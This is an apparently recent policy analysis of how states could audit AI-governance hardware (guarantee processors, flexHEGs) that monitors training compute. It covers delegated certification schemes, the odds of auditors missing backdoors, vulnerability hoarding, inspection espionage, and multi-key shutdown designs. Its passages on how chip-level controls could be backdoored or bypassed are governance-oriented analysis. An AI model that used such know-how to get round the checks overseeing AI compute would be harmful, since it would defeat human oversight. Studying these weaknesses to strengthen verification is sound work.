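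Inspection procedures could also go out of date. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, those of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held since 1997 because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities turn over every 6 to 24 months. A guarantee processor will probably change more slowly than the models it monitors, particularly if it uses an old manufacturing process, but firmware and methods of attack will change between treaty conferences. The treaty should therefore specify the result, such as a minimum detection rate in blind trials, and leave the methods to technical annexes that members can revise without a new ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a simpler procedure for technical changes to its annexes.

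A member that wants to escape inspection could still treat every new attack as proof that no audit is reliable. During the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban cited a real technique for muffling an explosion in a large cavity, but assumed the conditions most favourable to the cheat. Daley proposes agreeing beforehand which attackers the system has to withstand, having independent teams repeat the tests, and publishing confidence intervals. Anyone who asks for more access would then have to produce evidence that the existing access is insufficient.

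### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to observe some loosely worded principles. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington did not issue a matching statement at the time.

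In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and added a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI. Negotiators will need to use more exact terms than these if they hope to define a training run.

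Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) had argued in July that shared approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities could be among the most valuable results of the talks. A week after Bessent's speech, though, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

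Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. He also said he would not allow strong regulation. Bessent was more specific, saying that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

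None of the agreements announced by late November limits training, gives anyone a right to inspect, or mentions governance hardware. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already ruled out letting the dialogue "drift toward global governance", which seems to exclude an audit body with a wide mandate. An exchange of testing methods has a better chance of being agreed, and it could include a joint trial of chip examination.

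Mid-sized states could start without either of them. Six such states could fund four specialists in specifications and proofs, two teams of eight firmware reviewers each, a laboratory with ten staff, and five managers. On the same assumptions as before, this pool of 35 people would cost about $15 million a year, or $2.5 million per state, and could image 15 chips. No guarantee processor exists to audit yet, but the pool could practise on OpenTitan chips and publish its detection rates. The pool would need a factory willing to share a layout, and asking for a layout now would show how much access the industry is prepared to give.

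## Relying on another party's audit

That pool does not exist yet, and even its members would have to accept some findings they could not check. Delegated trust means relying on another party's audit instead of doing one's own. A government can delegate the auditing of some of the seven claims and audit the others itself. For each claim it delegates, it has to decide whose findings to accept, how thorough the audit must be and which parts to check again.

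The small state in the earlier example should check claim 1 itself, because only its own negotiators know what they agreed to. It should also check claim 3, which takes an engineer a few days. It has to delegate most of the rest. It should demand the most thorough audits where one failure would affect every device, such as a backdoor in the design or a Trojan on the masks. One good laboratory may be enough to audit the enclosure, because an attacker who can open it still has to reach each device.

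### Choosing an auditor

Allies are usually the easiest to ask. They may share raw data and let the state's engineers sit in on the audit. But an ally can also want a way into the device. In Miller's account of Crypto AG, the CIA's targets included the NATO members Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

A neutral state has fewer obvious reasons to cheat, which is partly why governments bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG. But in November 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence services were behind the company. A neutral country can still host work that both sides oversee, which would leave less to the host's honesty. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests a neutral data centre of this kind for checking computations.

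Commercial laboratories work for any client. The manufacturer usually pays for the audit and controls the full report, so a state should commission the audit itself or share the cost with other buyers. Even then, the laboratory will earn most of its income from manufacturers. Rival chip-producing states have some of the best examiners and good reason to look for flaws in each other's devices, and a third state can read both reports. An international body would have to report its findings to all its members equally, but nobody has set one up.

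The state can test any of these auditors with planted flaws before relying on it. An auditor that misses 30% of flaws would find all nine planted flaws only 4% of the time, so finding all nine is decent evidence of a lower miss rate, at least for similar flaws.

### What certificates oblige other states to accept

Governments have relied on each other's hardware audits for decades through the Common Criteria, but within narrow limits. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers certificates up to EAL2, the second-lowest of seven assurance levels. Coverage extends to EAL4 only for products that follow a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements for one type of product written by an international group that the members have endorsed. Without such a profile, members are only required to recognize an EAL6 certificate up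 to EAL2.

EAL4 is the lowest level at which the standard requires developers to show evaluators their source code, or a chip's design code. The audits that members normally commit to accepting therefore don't require anyone to read the code, though members may choose to accept higher-level audits.

States could widen recognition for a guarantee processor by writing a profile for it. Common Criteria announced a profile for dedicated security components, a related type of product, in September 2020. The group that developed it had published its first draft document for comment in December 2016, so states would need to start long before they wanted to install the processors.

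A smaller group of government agencies from eight European countries went further in SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), accepting each other's certificates up to EAL4, and higher ones for agreed types of product. The first such type was smart cards and similar devices, for which the group's testing documents supported evaluations up to EAL7. Certifiers had to prove extra competence to qualify for the higher levels. A new certifier needed every member's consent and had to carry out a certification while existing members observed.

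The group excluded purely commercial certifiers because it wanted trust between governments. Its members were close partners, but they could still reject a certificate for a product they meant to use to protect classified information. A device that monitors a rival's AI programme is at least as sensitive as such a product.

The European Union has since replaced its members' national schemes with a common one, the EUCC. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) has applied since 27 February 2025. According to *One Year of EUCC*, by the testing company atsec, the national schemes could not issue new certificates from the start of March 2026. The regulation has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", based on the standard's five grades of resistance to attack. "High" covers the top three. Certifiers can normally award the top two only to smart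 cards and similar devices, hardware with security boxes, and products that follow certain approved profiles.

Private companies can now certify products at the "high" level if a national authority authorises them. atsec's certification arm is authorised up to the fourth grade and plans to work with atsec's own laboratories in Sweden and Germany. National authorities must approve those laboratories too, but a state that accepted such a certificate would be relying on one corporate group both to test the product and to review the test.

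According to ENISA's *EUCC*, non-EU members of the wider arrangement still accept EUCC certificates from public certifiers. If the certifier is private, a national authority must oversee that particular certificate. ENISA calls this a short-term solution, and the two systems have not yet established full mutual recognition.

Certification may also become more political. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed new restrictions on "high-risk" suppliers of technology for data centres, telecoms networks and cloud services. These suppliers could no longer obtain EU certificates, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026). The proposal names no companies, but Armangau (2026) reported that officials linked it to long-standing concerns about Chinese firms, notably Huawei. If the proposal became law, a third state could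 infer nothing about the quality of a Chinese guarantee processor's engineering from its lack of an EU certificate.

Even a high-level certificate covers only part of what a verifier needs to know. Evaluators test a product against a list of security claims that the applicant can write itself. Those claims could cover whether the device protects its keys but omit whether it counts operations correctly. The manufacturer also promises that the products it sells are "strictly identical" to the one evaluated, but that does not rule out a Trojan in later batches. Each certificate applies only to particular versions. A December 2025 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, defines major and minor changes to a certified product, and that distinction would matter a great deal for firmware that changes every three months.

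Evaluators may also assume attackers weaker than a great power. Harack would not count on today's commercial confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Certificates for commercial chips warrant the same caution.

In 2017, Estonia learned of a flaw in about 750,000 of its identity cards, which used an Infineon chip of a type that had passed evaluation at EAL5 or above. Researchers at Masaryk University in Czechia and their colleagues had found, by studying the keys without seeing the design, that the chip's software chose the prime numbers for RSA keys from too small a set. An attacker could therefore work out a private key from the public one. The researchers told Infineon in February, but Estonia found out only at the end of August, from the researchers. Estonia recovered because the cards could also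 use elliptic-curve cryptography. It suspended the affected keys in November while people updated their cards.

### Private firms that review data-centre firmware

For firmware that changes often, the most relevant model is probably S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, launched it in 2023 with three approved review firms. In June 2026, ivision (2026) said it was one of ten approved firms. The programme covers firmware in processors, accelerators, network cards and storage devices. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* says its aims include reducing duplicate audits and vendors' objections to sharing their source code.

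*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes how NCC Group, one of the review firms, reviews a device. Reviewers first write or check a threat model, which sets out who might attack the device and how. They then look for flaws in individual components, which involves reading source code. Deeper reviews also cover interactions between components and, at the third level, physical attacks. In one device, reviewers found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected area, which would have let one attack the other. The firm tests again after the vendor fixes the flaws, and when a new version comes out, it concentrates on the changes.

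Devices do not pass or fail an OCP S.A.F.E. review. The vendor gets the full report in confidence, and IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) describes the public version as a digitally signed short report. According to Microsoft, the short reports cover where the firmware came from, whether its developers used secure practices and how reviewers checked it for vulnerabilities, and data-centre operators can use them to decide whether to install a device. Until January 2026 the programme offered no guidance on what vendors should build. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that a companion standard now sets requirements for particular types of device.

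S.A.F.E. would suit quarterly updates better than a five-year certificate would. But the vendor picks the reviewer, and nothing from the review is published unless the vendor asks. A vendor has to publish the short report to claim endorsement, and a reviewer can withhold that report if the vendor supplied too little information. Neither rule stops a dishonest vendor from trying several reviewers. If each reviewer misses a backdoor 30% of the time, a vendor who hires three separately has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one clean report to publish. A state should therefore ask vendors to register every review before it starts and publish every result. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register drug trials in advance for much the same reason.

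### How medicines regulators rely on one another

In 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that fewer than 30% of medicines regulators had the capacity to do their job fully. The others still have to decide which medicines to allow. WHO's 2021 guidance describes two ways to use a stronger regulator's work. Under recognition, a regulator accepts the stronger regulator's decision. Under reliance, it gives the stronger regulator's assessment significant weight but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it.

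WHO has a procedure to support reliance. Its assessors examine a medicine and inspect the factory. If the manufacturer agrees, WHO gives the full reports in confidence to national regulators, which aim to decide within 90 days. A regulator can still refuse the medicine, in which case it explains its reasons to WHO. Regulators that use the reports can spend their limited staff time on questions foreign assessors cannot settle, such as whether the product on offer is the one WHO assessed and whether it will survive storage in a hot climate.

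A state with three software engineers could work the same way. It would read full audit reports on the design, silicon and casing, and use its engineers to confirm that the devices and firmware it receives are the ones the auditors examined. It could refuse a device without accusing anyone of sabotage, because refusal would be an ordinary result of the procedure.

Even full reports depend on honest data. In 2014, French inspectors found manipulation in the original electrocardiogram recordings from studies that the Indian company GVK Biosciences had run for makers of generic medicines. A summary of the studies would not have revealed it. Regulators across Europe had accepted the company's studies, and in January 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 products.

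Relying on another party's assessment is safer for medicines than for governance hardware. A strong regulator usually approves medicines for its own population as well, and rarely gains anything if they fail abroad. Doctors also report side effects after approval, whereas a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses it. States can copy the procedure used for medicines, but they can't assume an auditor shares their interests, so they need more than one auditor.

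### How many auditors, and from where

Suppose each auditor misses a particular backdoor with probability 0.3. Three independent auditors all miss it with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all three share a blind spot or collude, in which case none of them reports it. The probability that the backdoor goes unreported is then 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.124, which is more than four times as high.

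The table gives the chance that nobody reports the backdoor. Adding auditors from the same background hardly reduces this chance, which cannot fall below 10% however many there are. Suppose eight of those ten percentage points come from shared loyalties and two from methods that examiners everywhere use. Choosing auditors from rival blocs might then remove the eight points due to loyalty but leave the two due to common methods.

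| Auditors | Fully independent | 10% shared risk | 2% shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.181 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.124 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.022 |

Two auditors from rival blocs do better than three from the same bloc, and about as well as four. Diversity can also matter more than skill. If three auditors from one bloc improved to missing only 20% of backdoors each, the chance that all three miss a backdoor would fall from 0.124 to 0.107. Replacing them with auditors from different blocs who are as fallible as the original three would lower it to 0.046. These percentages are invented, but the floor would exist with other numbers too.

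Auditors can miss a technical flaw for many years. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, showed that Infineon's cryptographic library leaked information about signing keys through a chip's electromagnetic emissions. By NinjaLab's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. These evaluations were not all independent, because the products shared a library and laboratories could reuse earlier results, as the European Commission's regulation still allows. A state that pays for a second audit should therefore ask for different methods as well as different people, and forbid the second team to start from the first team's results.

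### When rivals agree

A report that finds no flaws in one bloc's device is especially credible if it comes from the other bloc, which would have gained from exposing one. The rival's examiners must have had full access and signed their findings before seeing anyone else's. The rival should also run the same device in data centres that matter to it. A third state can check part of this by comparing firmware hashes with both blocs and insisting that all three take their devices from the same randomly chosen shipments.

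A third state can't rely on two rivals' audits if both rivals want the same backdoor. Suppose a guarantee processor accepts any firmware that both chip powers have signed. Neither fears the other, because each has a veto, but together they could switch off every other state's chips. Both could truthfully report that the design matches the specification and contains no hidden circuit. The third state would find this power by checking what the published update rules allow the two to do jointly. It should insist that firmware also needs a signature from at least one outside party.

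Agreement among rival auditors that a chip has no backdoor is also weaker evidence if each may keep a discovery for its own use. An auditor that finds 70% of backdoors but discloses only half of what it finds reports just 35% of them. Three such auditors working independently would all fail to report a given backdoor 27% of the time. An auditor that finds only 40% but reports them all, because it has no use for a backdoor, is slightly more valuable than any one of the three. Pairing examiners from rival sides would make it harder to hide a discovery, but the two sides would then no longer be searching independently.

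When rivals disagree about a device, a state with no laboratory can use the fact that an accusation is much easier to check than a report that found nothing wrong. For firmware, the accuser can supply the input that opens the backdoor, and anyone can replay it. For silicon, the accuser can give the position of the altered cell, and a third laboratory can open another chip from the same batch and look at that spot instead of imaging the whole chip. If the accuser offers nothing that others can check, the state should ask for more evidence before it rejects the device.

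### A checklist for a state with no laboratory

The state has the best chance of getting these terms before it signs the agreement or buys the devices.

1. Name the auditors for each delegated claim. For the design and the silicon, choose at least two from different blocs, and check their owners and clients.

2. Fix what each report has to contain. Besides the hashes, sample size and detection rate that an audit body would publish, each should list the layers imaged and the properties tested. The properties should come from the agreement, not from the manufacturer.

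3. Get the raw data. The state should get the same material for rechecking as a member of a pooled team. If the factory won't release its layout, the state can ask to have comparison software run on it in place. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties could inspect the code before it ran on data that stayed private. The computer that runs it then becomes one more device to trust.

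4. Keep reserve samples. The state should draw a few extra devices at random from each batch and store them under its own seal. EU rules make the manufacturer keep a specimen for at least five years after a certificate's withdrawal, but only the certifier and the national authority can demand to see it. A safe costs little, and the samples let the state order a test years later.

5. Secure the right to re-test at any competent laboratory, without the maker's consent. At half a million dollars per chip, the earlier estimate for an audit body, examining three chips would cost about $1.5 million, so several states may want to share the bill.

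6. Repeat some audits without warning. A second firm could redo one of the four firmware reviews each year, chosen by lot after the first firm has signed all four. An auditor that skimped on one review a year would have a 76% chance of having a skimped review picked within five years. For comparison, the EU requires national authorities to sample at least 4% of certificates each year.

7. Require notice of any flaw on the day the maker or an auditor confirms it. Estonia would have gained about six months.

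8. Keep the decision at home. A named official should accept or refuse each audit in writing, with advice from two or three engineers who can read the reports and have no other duty that depends on a yes.

9. Set an end date. Acceptance should lapse with each new firmware version, set of masks or change of factory, and the state should renew it only after seeing the new evidence.

10. Agree how to withdraw. The state should be able to stop relying on an auditor, or on the device's reports, without leaving the agreement. Its chips should keep running on the last firmware it accepted while another auditor investigates. Under the EU scheme, a certifier can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend that to a year in all. A quarterly update deadline would leave less time than that, so the state has to negotiate a grace period before the designers fix the update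 rules.

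## Keeping audit capacity from becoming a source of leverage

The terms in that checklist protect a state better against a careless or dishonest auditor than against a skilled one that exploits what it learns. An examiner who finds a backdoor can report it, keep it secret for later use, or announce that it exists without letting anyone check. A government that controls the only laboratories allowed to approve a device can decide who gets to sell it.

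The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a general form of this power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for money, data and parts tend to develop hubs, because newcomers connect where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that most international banks use. The United States searched SWIFT's records for signs of terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

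Hardware auditing also has hubs, because few laboratories can test a secure chip or its casing. Their staff see layouts and unrepaired flaws, and their refusal can hold up a sale. The theory fits accusations less well, because a government that controls no hub can still damage a product by calling it unsafe, as long as nobody else can test the claim.

### Keeping a flaw for one's own use

When a US agency finds a software or hardware flaw that the maker doesn't know about, a board of officials from several agencies decides whether to disclose it or keep it for intelligence, police or military work. The charter for this process, which the White House published in November 2017, favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. Once a year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept. The NSA, which uses such flaws to collect intelligence, runs the board's secretariat. Confidentiality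 agreements with companies or foreign partners can also limit what the board may disclose. An unclassified report on 2023 counted 39 disclosures but did not give the number of flaws the agencies kept.

Keeping a flaw secret can harm everyone else, as it did when the NSA kept one in Microsoft Windows. According to The Washington Post, the agency used EternalBlue, its attack on the flaw, for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many users had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry malware used EternalBlue to disrupt organisations around the world, including British hospitals.

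China's rules, in force since 1 September 2021, also cover flaws that private companies find. Makers of network products must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers may tell the maker, but they may not give unpublished details to any other organisation or person abroad. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how such reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company did not promptly tell it about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains the software.

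Both systems would conflict with a joint audit of governance hardware. If a pool's members promise to give one another the same notice on the same day, a Chinese laboratory that kept the promise could break Chinese law, and the US government could classify an American examiner's findings. The founding agreement would need an explicit exemption from such rules, and each member would have to write that exemption into domestic law before the first audit.

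### A charge that others cannot test

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had let NVIDIA resume selling the H20 in China.

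The regulator's notice, as quoted by TRT World, gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The first was true, since the Chip Security Act was already before Congress. But even if both were true, they would not show that the H20 contained tracking or shutdown technology. The notice identified no command, circuit or piece of firmware that another laboratory could examine.

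NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", CTV News reported in *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Outsiders could not test that claim either, because the design is secret, so a third country considering the chip had no way to judge between the two claims.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. It can still affect sales, because a Chinese cloud company whose regulator has questioned a chip has good reason to buy a different one. No public technical finding had settled whether the H20 contained a backdoor by the time both governments turned to a stronger chip, the H200.

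Publishing a guarantee processor's design would make such an accusation harder to sustain, because other states could expect the accuser to show them the flaw. But most states could not check even a precise accusation about the silicon itself if the chip were made on a leading-edge process.

### Making trade wait for a test

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attached a testing condition to exports of the H200 and similar chips to China. Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test a sample that it picks itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no interest in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms that the chips' processing power, memory and connection speeds do not exceed the figures in the licence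 application.

The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, can disqualify a laboratory "at any time and for any reason". An exporter using that laboratory then loses the more lenient licensing policy until it names another.

The test has a legitimate purpose, which is to stop exporters from shipping faster chips than their licences allow. But the conditions exclude all laboratories in other countries, including the Dutch one that did a fifth of the world's Common Criteria evaluations in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security also announced the test as a check on "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only performance, so a Chinese buyer worried about backdoors would learn nothing about them from the certificate.

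Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The test added little to the government's power over this trade, since the Bureau could already refuse any licence. A similar testing clause would give the state that wrote it much more power over a trade that was otherwise unrestricted, such as the sale of guarantee processors under a treaty.

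China turned out to be a poor target for this kind of pressure. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). NVIDIA then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in its third quarter. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Technopolis News adds that China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, and quotes a Georgetown researcher who says Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips. A supplier has little leverage over a buyer willing to go without, but most states have no chip industry to fall back on, so the same condition would constrain them more.

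### Punishing an auditor

Since 2023, the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights has helped expose some of Huawei's closely guarded secrets, including how much its AI chips still relied on foreign parts. On 9 October 2025, China put the firm on its Unreliable Entity List, which bars it from doing business with organisations or individuals in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025).

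MOFCOM, China's Ministry of Commerce, gave a single set of reasons for listing a group of foreign firms. It accused them of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China, and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which charge applied to TechInsights or mention the work on Huawei. The claim that it listed TechInsights as punishment for that work is therefore an inference, though the third charge makes it a natural one.

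Under a trade truce in November 2025, China ended its March 2025 listings of some American firms and kept its April listings suspended, as Geopolitechs' *China drops non-tariff retaliation to honor U.S. deal* describes. TechInsights, a Canadian firm, was listed later. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, records the listing of TechInsights and nine subsidiaries, and still showed no revocation date in May 2026.

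The listing does not prevent TechInsights from buying a Huawei product in another country and taking it apart. It may affect auditing mainly by deterring other laboratories, because one that earns a third of its income in China would hesitate to accept a contract to examine a Chinese guarantee processor. A state commissioning such work should ask how much of the laboratory's business depends on the country that made the device.

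### Using inspections to spy

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq repeatedly accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams for three years and had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Radio relays sent pictures to Baghdad from UNSCOM's cameras around the country, and American technicians had hidden antennas in the relays that could pick up Iraqi military communications.

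UNSCOM also worked openly with several intelligence services because it needed their help to find what Iraq was hiding. That made it hard for outsiders, and probably for insiders too, to tell when a service was assisting the inspections and when it was exploiting them.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes, and never returned. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Hans Blix, who led the new body, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that his inspectors would give none in return. The new inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002, which left a gap of almost four years in the inspections.

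Inspectors of governance hardware would need similar rules. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for attempts to get around flexHEGs and report them to the international body, as they do with nuclear programmes. An agency has a strong reason to report a rival's cheating, but much less reason to report a flaw in the device that it could exploit itself. An inspector on loan from that agency would have the same conflict of interest.

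### Control of the tools that find flaws

A state short of firmware reviewers can now get some help from AI models that find flaws in code, but the companies that make the strongest models, and their home governments, decide who may use them. Anthropic first limited Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, after the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. It then released a less powerful version more widely. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Some early testers, such as Cisco, kept the preview, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those cut off.

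Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). ENISA got access in September, three months after Anthropic promised it, but still could not use the newer Mythos 5.1 (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to American public-sector security teams that pass verification (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix*, 2026).

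Restricting such a model is reasonable, since attackers can use it to find flaws as easily as auditors can. But three months is a full update cycle for a flexHEG whose firmware changes quarterly. A European reviewer who had planned to rely on Mythos would have had to assess one version without it, while American reviewers had no such gap. When a state uses a model on someone else's servers, the operator may also be able to see which firmware the state is examining and what it found. States can reduce both risks by keeping a model they run on their own computers, even if it finds fewer flaws.

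Governments may also try to control the research itself. On 3 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

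The two companies' joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), does not mention such a request or announce a pause. The companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

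Anyone who could forge the signatures on governance hardware's attestations could fake reports as easily as a manufacturer that had kept the devices' keys. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but they said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. As a simple precaution, designers of a guarantee processor can therefore use those standards for attestation and firmware signing from the start.

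### What capable auditors give everyone else

Weakening the best auditors would solve none of these problems, and it would leave the companies that design and make the chips as the only ones who know what is in them. A good audit is also a public good once its results are published, because states that paid nothing for it can use them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Any government considering HAWK for its own devices could take that result into account.

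However, the July findings affected no system in use, while the December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on every day. The companies did not publish the details of the December findings. Delaying publication gives users time to switch, but until then it also gives an advantage to the governments that already know the details.

Rival states have their own reasons to expose flaws in each other's hardware. A Chinese laboratory that found a real backdoor in an American guarantee processor could embarrass Washington and win customers for Chinese hardware by revealing it. But it would do so only if Beijing gained more from exposing the backdoor than from using it. American intelligence officials use the term "nobody but us" for flaws they believe no other country could exploit. These are the safest flaws for a great power to keep, and the ones weaker states are least likely to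 find without help.

How long a flaw stays secret depends on how often others find it independently, and the evidence on that rate is mixed. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of flaws each year. At that rate, 75% would still be secret after five years. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) estimated rediscovery at 15–20% a year, which would leave 33–44% secret after the same period.

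A guarantee processor should do better than either estimate, because it is small and several teams would keep examining it. If three rival teams each have a 30% chance a year of finding and reporting a given flaw, the flaw has a 34% chance of staying secret for one year and a 12% chance of staying secret for two. A state that hoards flaws could not count on keeping them secret for long. This benefit disappears if the rivals also hoard the flaws they find.

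States that abuse an audit can also lose it. American intelligence gained three years of intercepted communications from UNSCOM, but the scandal made Iraq's long-standing accusation of spying credible and discredited the inspections. Cutting others off from a test encourages them to build their own, which weakens the hub. The risk of such losses restrains a government that expects to need the audit again, but does little to restrain one that sees a single large gain, such as shutting down a rival's chips in a crisis.

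### Which safeguards hold, and who could defeat them

A disclosure deadline requires an auditor to report every flaw within, say, 30 days of finding it. An auditor can easily evade the deadline because nobody else knows when it found the flaw, and a government can evade it by classifying the finding. The deadline mainly discourages delay by honest auditors and embarrassed manufacturers.

Planted flaws that look like backdoors an intelligence agency would want make it riskier for an auditor to hide what it finds. An auditor that conceals half of such flaws would conceal at least one of four planted ones 94% of the time. Any single omission could be an honest miss, so the organisers would need to watch for a pattern, such as reliably finding minor bugs but missing the valuable ones. They would also have to make sure no planted flaw reaches a working device.

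Keeping auditors separate from the holders of signing keys prevents one organisation from both discovering a flaw and signing an update that exploits or preserves it. But a government with legal power over both organisations, such as the United States over an auditor in California and a key holder in Virginia, can defeat the separation with two secret orders. The agreement should therefore also place them in different jurisdictions, although two allied governments could still cooperate to get around this.

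Chips that an outsider can disable need the strongest protection. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, and advise particular caution with mechanisms that can also be used for enforcement. One of their remedies is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Suppose seven states each hold one key, and each has a 20% chance of approving an abusive shutdown. The last column assumes that four of the seven are allies who always act together.

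| Signatures needed | Holders who can block | Chance of abuse, all independent | Chance of abuse, four allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 0.001% | 0.2% |

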